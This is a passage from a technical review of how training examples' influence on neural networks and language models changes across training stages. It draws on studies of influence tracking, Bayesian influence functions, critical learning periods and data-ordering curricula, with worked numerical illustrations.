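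The tracker compares the real run with a run that never uses a particular example. Let $G_t$ be the test loss without the example minus the test loss with it, after $t$ steps of training. The example's influence in the window between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ is the change in this gap:

$$Q^{[t_1,t_2]}(z) = G_{t_2} - G_{t_1}$$

Suppose the gap is 5 units at the end of the early stage, 7 at the end of the middle stage and 6 at the end of training. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the gap starts at 0 and changes by 5, 2 and −1 over the three windows. These changes add up to 6, the example's effect on the final test loss.

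Xu and Wu estimate the gaps without a second run. They use the propagation formula to estimate the difference between the two runs' parameters at the start and end of a window, then multiply each difference by the test gradient at that point. The estimate at the start of the window depends only on the steps taken so far, so it could serve as a forecast, although computing it requires a backward pass through the early stage.

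A late value combines the effect of training on the example again with the growth or shrinkage of differences that its earlier appearances caused. The −1 above could therefore arise because the run without the example caught up by learning the same thing from other data, even if the network learned nothing harmful from the example near the end.

### How well the stages agree

Xu and Wu compared the stages for logistic regression and for a neural network with two hidden layers of eight units each. They trained both models on four binary classification tasks: distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens (MNIST), distinguishing the letter A from B (EMNIST), distinguishing newsgroup posts about PC hardware from those about Mac hardware, and predicting from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult).

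They divided each run into three stages at the points where the training loss departed most from a smooth exponential curve. The average Kendall correlations over 16 runs were:

| Model and data | Early–middle | Early–late | Middle–late | Early–whole run | Middle–whole run | Late–whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroups | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
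| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Logistic regression, EMNIST | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Neural network, Adult | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Neural network, newsgroups | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Neural network, MNIST | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Neural network, EMNIST | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

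The early and late influence rankings of the MNIST images have little in common in either model, while those of the newsgroup posts agree fairly well. Xu and Wu conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture because the two models show similar patterns on the same data. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because it comes from only two models, both very small.

The MNIST figures may partly reflect how easy the task is. If a model can already tell ones from sevens by the late stage, removing an image at that point changes the loss very little, so small estimation errors can reorder the ranking. Xu and Wu checked the tracker's whole-run values against retraining, but that doesn't establish how accurate the much smaller late-stage values are.

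### Why the early ranking can match the total

The early ranking has a correlation of at least 0.69 with the whole-run ranking in every row, even for MNIST. The correlation can be this high because the whole-run value includes the early value, as with the five examples in the first section. A simple calculation shows how much this overlap can contribute to the correlation.

Suppose an example's influence in each of the three stages is an independent random number, with a standard deviation of 3 in the early stage, 1.5 in the middle and 1 in the late stage. Influence in one stage then doesn't help predict influence in another. The variances add up to 9 + 2.25 + 1 = 12.25, so the total influence has a standard deviation of 3.5. Each stage's correlation with the total is its own standard deviation divided by 3.5, which is 0.86 for the early stage, 0.43 for the middle and 0.29 for the late stage.

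These are Pearson correlations. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives a conversion for normally distributed data, known as Greiner's relation:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin \rho$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's coefficient and $\tau$ is Kendall's. The three figures become 0.66, 0.28 and 0.18, compared with 0.74, 0.81 and 0.20 for the neural network on MNIST. Independent stages can therefore account for most of the early stage's agreement with the total, but not the middle stage's. In the real network the early and middle rankings had a correlation of 0.56, so early influence did predict some of what came next.

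The late stage probably had little effect on the totals in that network. Late influence had a correlation of 0.20 with influence over the whole run, the same as with influence in the middle stage. The whole-run total includes late influence, so the first correlation would have been higher if late influence had made up a sizeable part of the total.

This overlap helps in predicting an example's effect over the whole run. If most of that effect is settled by the end of the early stage, measuring it then gives a good forecast. But the correlation of 0.74 is not evidence that the same examples will stay influential. Testing that would require comparing the early value with the sum of the middle and late values.

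Xu and Wu note that influence measured in the middle stage also agrees well with influence over the whole run, and suggest that measuring it halfway through may be enough. The same caution applies, since the total includes the middle value.

### How subtraction can lower the early–late correlation

Comparing early with late influence biases the correlation in the opposite direction, toward negative values. In a run with two stages, the late value is the final gap minus the early gap. If the early and final gaps were uncorrelated and had equal variance, this subtraction alone would produce a Pearson correlation of −0.71 between the early and late values.

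Other fields have the same problem. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity*, a paper on metabolism, describes a simulation that drew people's resting and total energy use as independent random numbers. Resting use was still negatively correlated with activity use, because the researchers calculated activity use by subtracting resting use from the total.

In training, the subtraction matters most when early effects fade. Suppose late training removes 80 per cent of every early gap, and training on either of two examples again in the late stage adds 1 unit:

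| Example | Early gap | Early effect that survives | Added by late appearances | Final gap | Late value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 | −7.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −2.2 |

A ranks first by early influence and by final effect, but B ranks first by late value, even though the late appearances of both were equally useful. The correlation between early influence and late value can therefore be weak or negative even if each example's usefulness doesn't change. Isolating the late appearances requires removing an example only from the late batches, as Wang and colleagues did for the last epoch on MNIST.

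### Trends in individual examples

Xu and Wu also ran a more direct experiment that avoids the subtraction. They picked 256 training examples at random. For each example and each of 20 epochs, they removed the example from that epoch only, retrained for the epoch and recorded the change in loss. Because the changes shrink as training proceeds, they put the values from each epoch on a common scale. They then fitted a straight line to each example's 20 values and sorted the examples into four groups by whether the trend was statistically significant, whether it went up or down, and how much the values fluctuated.

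Most examples were "stable influencers". Their share ranged from 65 per cent for logistic regression on Adult to 98 per cent for the neural network on the same data. For the neural network on MNIST, 67 per cent were stable, 10 per cent were "early influencers", whose influence declined relative to the others, and 21 per cent were "late bloomers", whose influence rose. The influence of the remaining 2 or 3 per cent fluctuated strongly.

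Two thirds of the examples were stable in the network with an early–late correlation of only 0.18. Both results are possible because an example can count as stable merely when its 20 noisy values show no clear trend. If most examples stay close to the average, small random changes are enough to shuffle their order. The two experiments also measure different things, since removing an example from one epoch shows only its effect by the end of that epoch. Some of the trends may be accidental, since at the usual 5 per cent significance level about one example in twenty would appear to have a trend by chance.

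### Wrong labels are easier to rank

Xu and Wu ran the search for flipped MNIST labels from the first section with logistic regression and two neural networks, each time inspecting as many images as they had mislabelled. The average results over 16 runs, with 25 and then 51 flipped labels, were:

| Model | Flipped labels | Found from first epoch | Found from last epoch | Found from whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
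| Logistic regression | 25 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Neural network | 25 | 20.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Convolutional network | 25 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression | 51 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 48.7 |
| Neural network | 51 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Convolutional network | 51 | 41.5 | 48.7 | 46.2 |

Random guessing would find two or three of the 25 flipped labels among roughly 250 images. The first epoch was therefore already very informative, even in the convolutional network, where it did worst. The last epoch did better in both neural networks, though only slightly in the simpler one. For logistic regression, the first epoch found five more of the 51 flipped labels than the last epoch did.

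In the convolutional network, the ranking from the last epoch found more of the 25 mislabelled images than leave-one-out retraining, which found 21.8. A ranking can evidently be better at detecting faults than at predicting effects over the whole run. Xu and Wu suggest that mislabelled images stand out more as the network converges because its treatment of correctly labelled images becomes more stable.

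Detection rates were much higher with a vision transformer, a larger image model with 86 million parameters. The researchers relabelled between 100 and 300 photographs of bramblings, a kind of finch, as daisies, and fine-tuned the pretrained model for one epoch. Ranking 1,000 photographs by influence then identified at least 98 per cent of the false daisies. However, that epoch was the entire fine-tuning run, so the experiment can't compare early influence with late influence. Birds and daisies are also easy to tell apart for a model that has already learned to recognize objects.

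### Examples that are useful only some of the time

Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels. For every batch, they approximated gradient alignment and skipped the examples with negative scores. About half the examples were used in each epoch, but the set kept changing a lot. Very few examples dropped out early for good or joined only late in training.

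They say the ranking changes because training on an example lowers its loss, which leaves less to gain from training on it again in the next epoch. Their method probably adds to the change, because a photograph that it skips remains unlearned and may become useful again. The ranking might have been steadier in a run that trained on every photograph in every epoch.

Yang and colleagues also tried the more usual procedure of scoring the data with a finished model, removing the harmful examples and training again. On the noisy CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell from 75.4 per cent to between 60.4 and 71.8, depending on the scoring method. On noisy newsgroup posts, it rose from 59.0 to about 63.4 per cent. Skipping examples during training gave 76.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 63.2 per cent on the newsgroup posts.

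The researchers think static scores failed on the photographs because an example that harms a finished model can help a new one that is still learning. The text models were already pretrained, so they had less to relearn. This explanation is plausible, but removing examples also left the image networks with fewer photographs to train on. Without a comparison that removed the same number at random, it is hard to tell how much of the loss in accuracy came from removing the wrong examples.

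Adding up an example's influence over several checkpoints can hide a change of sign. An example with a score of +5 early and −5 late gets a total of 0, the same as an example that never mattered. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports such a reversal in a network that learned about animals, where "dog" first helps and later hinders learning "sparrow". The sum may still be the right measure of how much training on the example changed the loss in total, but it is a poor guide to when the example should be used. When the sign reverses, a score from the first checkpoint alone would also predict the wrong sign later.

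### Groups move less than individuals

Rankings can be unstable because many training examples can substitute for one another. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compares attributions across random seeds and checkpoints for models pretrained on synthetic tables. Grouping training tasks by the process that generated them raised stability from 0.85 to 0.91 with influence functions and from 0.80 to 0.84 with TracIn. These gains are modest, and the results don't separate the effect of changing the checkpoint from that of changing the seed.

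Changes in individual ranks may not matter much for selecting a large subset. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) compared subsets chosen with gradients from 1, 4, 10, 15 or 20 checkpoints and found no detectable difference in test accuracy, so one early checkpoint was enough. However, the paper's selection method did about as well as established ones, and it cites a benchmark in which random selection was a strong competitor. If quite different subsets lead to similar accuracy, a small or changing difference between two rankings would be hard to detect from test accuracy.

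Scoring a pool of texts at four checkpoints normally requires four full sets of gradients. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) keeps the gradients from the first checkpoint and recomputes only a fraction of them at each later one. If that fraction is one tenth, the total falls from 4 full sets to 1.3. Comparing the recomputed scores with the old ones can also show, during training, whether the ranking has changed.

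### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues studied complete pretraining runs, using 18 configurations of Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Instead of validation loss, they measured how far each training step moved a model towards the parameters it had at the end. The contribution of the batch at step $t$ is

$$\text{Cont}(B_t) = \|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

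If a model is at (0, 0) and will end at (4, 0), a step to (1, 0) lowers its squared distance to the end from 16 to 9, so the step's contribution is 7. A step to (0, 1) would raise the squared distance to 17, so its contribution would be −1.

To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, they assume plain SGD. If $\Delta_z = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ is the example's share of the full update $\Delta_t$, then

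$$\text{Cont}(z) = 2\,\Delta_z \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \Delta_z \cdot \Delta_t$$

The first term is large when the example pushes the parameters towards their final values. The second penalizes large updates and accounts for overlap within the batch.

The public checkpoints don't include every step, so the researchers used the nearest saved parameters. They tested this approximation by rerunning three stretches of training for the smallest model. The Spearman correlation between approximate and exact contributions was 0.59 for the stretch from step 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for the one starting at step 10,000, and 0.95 for the one starting at step 100,000. The approximation is therefore least accurate early in training, the period that matters most for early forecasts.

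For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average contribution was highest at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1 per cent of texts pushed the model away from its final parameters, compared with 8 to 10 per cent near the end. Texts that a trained model predicted poorly contributed their largest share in the middle of the run.

The subjects of the texts that contributed most and least also changed during training. Early on, science and computing texts were common among the lowest 5 per cent of contributors. Later they became more common among the highest 5 per cent, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. Nishida and colleagues describe this as a shift from literature to science and technology. They sampled different texts at each stage, so the shift doesn't show that any particular text changed rank.

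The pattern is less general than described. Among the lowest contributors, models with at least 410 million parameters showed similar changes, but in the two smallest models the share of science and technology texts rose towards the end of training. Among the highest contributors, no single trend held for all six model sizes. Changing the starting parameters made little difference to the pattern, and changing the data order made somewhat more.

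### Parameter distance is not performance

A model can move closer to its final parameters or make better predictions without doing both. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections can move a network a long way in parameter space, but its output stays the same. Belrose and Scherlis's digit network also had thousands of directions in parameter space that barely affected its predictions. An example that moves a model along such a direction can make a large contribution yet have almost no influence on validation loss.

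Contribution also differs from the effect of removing an example. It treats the final parameters as fixed, although training without the example would have produced different ones, and it doesn't account for whether later steps undo the example's effect.

Nishida and colleagues replaced the final parameters with validation loss, computing gradient alignment with held-out texts on four subjects, including literature and science. Early in training, the highest-scoring examples came disproportionately from the same subject as the held-out texts, especially for science. Unlike the scores based on the final parameters, these scores did not consistently show the shift from literature to science and technology.

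The choice of measure also affects which part of training seems most important. In most of the Pythia models, parameter contribution peaked in the middle of training, whereas Wang and colleagues found that influence on the final validation loss was high at first, then low, and then rose.

### Moving the endpoint

Contribution depends on the final parameters, so nobody can calculate it during the run. A forecaster could substitute the latest checkpoint, but this would work only if the direction in which the parameters were moving changed little afterwards. Nishida and colleagues tested how much the endpoint matters for the 1.4-billion-parameter model by rescoring 1,000 texts from each of five stretches of training, beginning at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000, using the parameters at four earlier endpoints.

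Averaged over the five stretches, the Spearman correlation with the original scores was −0.55 with the endpoint at step 30,000, −0.17 at 70,000, 0.57 at 120,000 and 0.997 at 140,000. With the endpoint at step 30,000, only 6 per cent of the texts in the top 5 per cent were also in the original top 5 per cent, about what chance would produce. At step 140,000, 97 per cent were.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence against early forecasts than they seem, because several of the stretches of training come after the earlier endpoints. Suppose a model moves along a line and is at position 3 at step 30,000, 7 at step 80,000 and 10 at the end. At step 80,000, an example that pushes the model forward brings it closer to 10 and takes it further from 3. The examples that help most in reaching the final position therefore rank as the least helpful when measured against the earlier endpoint.

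This reversal could explain nearly all of the results. The table shows what the average would be if the ranking were exactly reversed in every stretch that follows the endpoint and exactly the same in every stretch that precedes it:

| Endpoint (step) | Stretches before it | Stretches after it | Average from reversal alone | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 4 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
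| 70,000 | 2 | 3 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| 120,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 140,000 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

Given the close match, the averages provide almost no evidence that the rankings disagreed before each endpoint. The match doesn't prove that they agreed, since different combinations of five correlations can have the same average. Only the texts from the stretch beginning at step 10,000 are relevant to a forecaster at step 30,000, because the other four stretches haven't happened yet. Nishida and colleagues report no separate correlation for that stretch.

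## Why can an example's influence grow, shrink or change sign?

What a network can gain from an example depends on what the network has already learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues demonstrate this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns 15 features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Some features are common to all eight, others only to the animals or only to the mammals. The network has one input unit for each item and 50 hidden units. It multiplies the input by two matrices, with no nonlinearity between them.

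### Broad distinctions first

The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Each distinction is a pattern in the data with a strength $s$, which is greater for broader distinctions. If the network's own version of the pattern starts at a small value $a_0$, gradient descent makes it grow as

$$a(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

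where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, and levels off at $s$. Suppose three distinctions have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and all start at 0.001. The network reaches the halfway point for them at times 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45, in units of $\tau$. It has learned 90 per cent of the strongest before it has learned 10 per cent of the next, so learning proceeds in stages even though the training procedure never changes.

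These stages can reverse the effect of one item on another. Each item has its own input unit, so items affect each other only through the second matrix, which they share. In that matrix, the dot product of two items' gradients is the overlap of their hidden activity multiplied by the overlap of their remaining errors. Once the network begins to represent both dog and sparrow as animals, their hidden activity overlaps positively. The sign then depends on the errors. In this simplified illustration, the first number is the error on features that all animals share and the second is the error on the difference between mammals and birds:

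| What the network has learned | Dog's error | Sparrow's error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither distinction | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Animals and plants | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Mammals and birds as well | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Training on "dog" at first lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both items teach the network about animals. After that, "dog" mainly teaches the network what sets mammals apart, which makes the predictions for "sparrow" worse. When the network has learned both distinctions, the effect disappears.

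Lee and colleagues found the same sequence in their network. Training on "dog" harmed "sparrow" most as the hidden representations of mammals and birds separated. It was already harming "pine" while the network was still learning to tell animals from plants.

### Influence as a covariance of losses

The classical influence function is a poor tool for following such changes, because it assumes a minimum of the loss and an invertible Hessian. Lee and colleagues use the Bayesian influence function instead. It considers a probability distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior, in which settings with a lower training loss are more probable. Let $\beta_i$ be a weight that multiplies the loss on example $i$, normally 1. The function measures how the expected loss on example $j$ responds to a small increase in that weight:

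$$\text{BIF}(z_i, z_j) = \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial \beta_i}\bigg|_{\beta=1} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

The covariance is positive when settings that give a low loss on one example also tend to give a low loss on the other. Suppose there are only two settings, and they are equally probable. The first gives losses of 0.2 on "dog" and 0.3 on "sparrow", and the second gives 0.6 and 0.5, so the covariance is 0.02. Raising the weight of "dog" from 1 to 1.1 shifts the probabilities to about 51 and 49 per cent. The expected loss on "sparrow" then falls from 0.400 to 0.398, which matches the drop of 0.1 × 0.02 given by the formula.

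Because of the minus sign, a negative Bayesian influence means that the example helps. The covariance itself is more convenient to read because it is positive when the example helps and negative when it harms.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that the classical influence function is the leading term of the Bayesian one for non-singular models, a class that excludes typical neural networks. To estimate the Bayesian version at a checkpoint, a program takes gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. It records the losses at these steps and computes their covariance.

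This works in the middle of training, even for examples the model has not seen yet. For an unseen example, the result measures how the model would respond to introducing it with a small weight. It doesn't include how later training would change that response, so it doesn't predict the example's effect on the final model.

### Influence within and between phases

Lee and colleagues explain sudden changes in influence with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models whose Hessians are not always invertible. In this theory, the posterior can shift from one region of parameter space to another as the evidence grows. The regions are called phases. During a transition between phases $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, the covariance splits into two parts:

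$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \underbrace{\pi_U \operatorname{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j) + \pi_V \operatorname{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)}_{\text{within phases}} + \underbrace{\pi_U \pi_V\, (\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between phases}}$$

Here $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in phase $U$. The between-phase part exists only during the transition and is largest for examples on which the phases differ most.

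Suppose the covariance is 0.02 within each phase, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the average loss on example $i$ by 0.4 and raises it on example $j$ by 0.4. The two gaps in the formula are then 0.4 and −0.4. If the phases are equally probable, the between-phase covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.04. The total covariance is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the example's influence changes from helpful to harmful.

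| Probability of phase $V$ | Within phases | Between phases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.02 | −0.0144 | 0.0056 |
| 50% | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.02 | −0.0144 | 0.0056 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The influence is harmful only while the probability of $V$ is between about 15 and 85 per cent. If the move to $V$ lowered both losses by 0.4, the between-phase part would be +0.04, and the total would peak at 0.06 without changing sign. The influence changes permanently only if the covariance within $V$ differs from the covariance within $U$.

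### Retraining without the dog

To check these measurements, Lee and colleagues retrained the small network without "dog" and compared the losses on the other items throughout training. The differences changed over training in much the same way as the Bayesian influence function and a formula they derived from gradient descent. The match with the Bayesian function is somewhat overstated, because they presented the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining. But the change of sign also appears in the retraining results, which don't depend on those settings.

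In the first section's experiment, each removal of "dog" lasted 100 epochs in a run of 10,000. Removal at around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to learning "cat". The large effect of removal at around epoch 6,000 was a benefit to "cat", because by then the network was learning to tell the two apart. For "sparrow" the critical point came earlier, as expected from the order in which the network learns the distinctions.

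This experiment is less informative about the finished model, because the researchers added up the differences in loss only over the 100 epochs when "dog" was missing. The network can eventually fit all eight items exactly, so if "dog" returns and training continues long enough, its brief absence probably makes almost no difference. An example can therefore have a strong, correctly measured influence early in training and hardly any effect on the final loss.

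### Tokens that help at one stage and hinder at another

Lee and colleagues also studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They averaged influence over classes of tokens, such as opening brackets or word endings. Very early in training, opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them.

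Another class consisted of tokens that complete a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, "Lovelace" is a good guess after the next "Ada". Language models develop attention heads that make this kind of prediction, called induction heads. Influence between such tokens began to change at around step 128, strengthened until around step 30,000, and then weakened. In a similar model with more frequent checkpoints, this influence rose sharply as the induction heads formed.

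The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters several times, using the same starting parameters and data order. In each run they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point. Without this change, the model formed induction heads at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference, while extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner, in some cases by step 5,000.

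The Bayesian influence measured in the unmodified run indicated which windows would help. An early measurement would therefore have correctly predicted the early effect but not the effect a few thousand steps later. However, the outcome measured was the strength of an attention head, and the intervention covered a whole class of tokens. The experiment also used only one set of starting parameters, so it is unclear how much the best window varies between runs. None of the language-model experiments tested the influence of individual texts by retraining without them.

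These reversals also depend on the target. When "dog" begins to harm "sparrow", it may still help "cat". An average validation loss combines both effects, so an example's influence on that average can be steadier than its influence on any single target, although the experiments don't show by how much.

### Training is not Bayesian learning

The phase argument treats training as if it were Bayesian learning with a growing dataset. Each phase has a score of approximately $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures complexity. The phase with the lowest score dominates. For example, a simple phase with $L = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 5$ dominates a complex one with $L = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 20$ until there are about 1,040 examples. The complex phase then dominates because its lower loss outweighs its higher complexity.

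In the animal network, $n$ stays at eight throughout training, so the network moves from stage to stage by taking more gradient steps, not by getting more data. A run of SGD also has only one set of parameters at a time, so it has no direct equivalent of being in two phases with equal probability. Lee and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as the main theoretical gap in their work.

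Both retraining and the gradient-descent equations show the change of sign in the animal network, so that finding doesn't depend on closing this gap. But interpreting a peak in an example's influence on a language model as a phase transition requires closing it. The agreement with the formation of induction heads makes that interpretation plausible, but gradual changes in the model could also produce a peak.

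### Critical learning periods

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) studied the importance of timing by damaging the data for part of a run. They compared neural networks with kittens that cannot use one eye early in life and never fully recover its vision. They blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs at the start of training, then trained for 160 more epochs on sharp ones. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network did much worse, with up to three times as many errors. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most damage when it started around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training.

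The type of damage also mattered. Networks recovered from a period of training on upside-down photographs or shuffled class labels. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred photographs learns that fine detail doesn't exist, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs.

The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the trace of the Fisher information, which is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. This trace is close to an average of squared GraNd scores. The correlation is some evidence that gradient lengths can indicate when a network is most sensitive to its data, but an average over the dataset can't show which photographs matter most.

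Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, connected these periods with learning in stages. Their network had two parallel pathways from input to output, and they temporarily stopped one from learning. When they did this early in training, the other pathway learned all the features. A pause in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late pause had almost no effect. The effect of an early pause was stronger in deeper networks.

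The damage is less permanent than it first appeared. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced the blur experiment and then reset the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to sharp photographs. This nearly closed the gap in accuracy. A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant rate. But a high rate evidently helps the network relearn. When Pawlak corrupted only some classes, the network kept confusing them with other classes. Resetting the learning rate helped less in this case, and overall accuracy could stay high enough to hide the problem.

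All of these experiments alter thousands of photographs at once. They show that what the model sees at the start of training can have lasting effects, but a single blurred photograph among 50,000 sharp ones may not have a lasting effect.

### High, low and rising influence in pretraining

Wang and colleagues found that average influence went through high, low and rising phases in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and they saw the same phases when they trained GPT-2 from scratch. They were studying the effect on validation loss, whereas Nishida and colleagues studied parameter contribution, which they found to peak in mid-training.

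Wang and colleagues attribute the phases to two opposing tendencies. Gradients are very large at first and shrink quickly, so the earliest batches make changes that later, smaller gradients don't fully erase. After about 2,000 iterations, the gradients shrink much more slowly. From then on, batches differ mainly in how much similar data follows them, and that later data replaces more of the effect of earlier batches.

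A simple calculation with ten equal stretches of training reproduces the pattern. The gradient has length 10 in the first stretch and length 1 in all the others, and each stretch preserves 80 per cent of any earlier change. At the end of the run, the first stretch has an effect of $10 \times 0.8^9 \approx 1.34$. The second has an effect of only $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, and the effect then rises to 0.41 for the sixth and 1 for the last. The long low phase can therefore occur even if the data in the middle is just as useful.

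In one example, they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs and used a validation text about a military video game that was also in the training set. After one epoch, the most influential training text was an article about the history of war. The exact copy of the validation text had appeared during the low phase, and later texts had replaced much of its effect. The copy ranked first at the end of the second and third epochs.

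The curve exaggerates the effect of the very first and last batches relative to those in between. Wang and colleagues divided each batch's influence by its learning rate to make the comparison fair, but a batch's actual effect includes the learning rate, which rose from a low value over the first 2,000 iterations and later declined. The estimates also treat AdamW as SGD, and Deng and colleagues found that errors are largest for the earliest steps.

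The final rise doesn't always occur either. Wang and colleagues didn't see it when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, but they did when they continued training on the Wikipedia articles for three epochs. They attribute that rise to overfitting on a small dataset.

### Selecting data for part of the run

The selection experiment provides separate evidence about timing because it doesn't use the influence estimates. During chosen periods of Pythia's training, Wang and colleagues drew twice as many texts as they needed for each batch, compared each text's gradient with that of a small validation batch, and kept the half whose gradients pointed in the most similar direction. Outside those periods, they drew batches at random.

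Selecting texts only at the very start of training gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting during the first 2,000 iterations and again after iteration 20,000 gave 96 per cent of that improvement with less than a fifth of the extra computation. Every strategy eventually used the whole dataset, so the experiment mostly tests the effect of the order of the texts, whereas pruning permanently removes some of them.

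The result shows when selection helps, but not that early scores predict a text's value. The program scored each text with the current model, just before deciding whether to use it. It never used a score from iteration 100 to choose a text at iteration 20,000, and nobody compared the scores with the effects of removing individual texts. Suppose every text in the opening phase has an influence between 8 and 12, and every text in the middle has an influence between 0 and 2. Choosing well matters more at the start, even if early gradients rank the early texts only slightly better than chance.

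### Where to put the best data

Experiments that reorder training data give less support for putting high-quality data early. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, sorted pretraining texts by existing quality scores and changed only their order. Putting the highest-scoring texts at the end improved the final model, while putting them only at the start did about as well as a random order. This may be partly because the amount of data was fixed, so using the best texts early left worse ones for later. In fine-tuning, the best order had high-scoring data at both the start and the end.

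Dai and colleagues used fixed scores, whereas Wang and colleagues compared gradients with the current model. The two results are compatible because a nearly untrained model may not be able to learn from a text that scores highly for quality.

The best position for good data in training also depends on the training settings. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) argues that placing good data late reduces the effect of noise, and that training on it in small batches lets the model learn more from it. Its proposed schedule lowers the batch size when the good data begins, keeps it low for a while and then raises it. The schedule improved a 15-billion-parameter model across 14 benchmarks.

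Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer an explanation based on weight decay. At each step, AdamW shrinks all parameters by a small fraction, the learning rate $\eta$ times the weight decay $\lambda$. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all updates, in which the update at step $i$ has the weight

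$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the contribution of every earlier update by 0.01 per cent. An update made 10,000 steps before the end keeps 37 per cent of its original size, and one made 50,000 steps before the end keeps less than 1 per cent. This shrinkage is in addition to the changes caused by curvature. Updates at the very end of training can also contribute very little if the learning rate has decayed close to zero.

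Bergsma and colleagues tested the finished model on each of its training batches to see which it had retained best. These batches usually came late in training, but not at the very end. They then trained ten 610-million-parameter models for each of several learning-rate schedules, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The best place for this text was where retention was highest. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70 per cent of training, the best place was before the drop.

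Wang and colleagues found that texts seen at the start of training had high influence, but there was no sign that early texts were retained especially well. Influence and retention can differ because a model may forget the details of an early text but keep the general skills it learned from it.

Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shape of the retention curve before training, with a correlation of about 0.98. They fitted a few constants on small models, then calculated the prediction from the learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size and amount of data per parameter. Their method uses no gradients from individual examples, so it makes the same prediction for every text in a batch.

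## Is it enough to score language-model data once?

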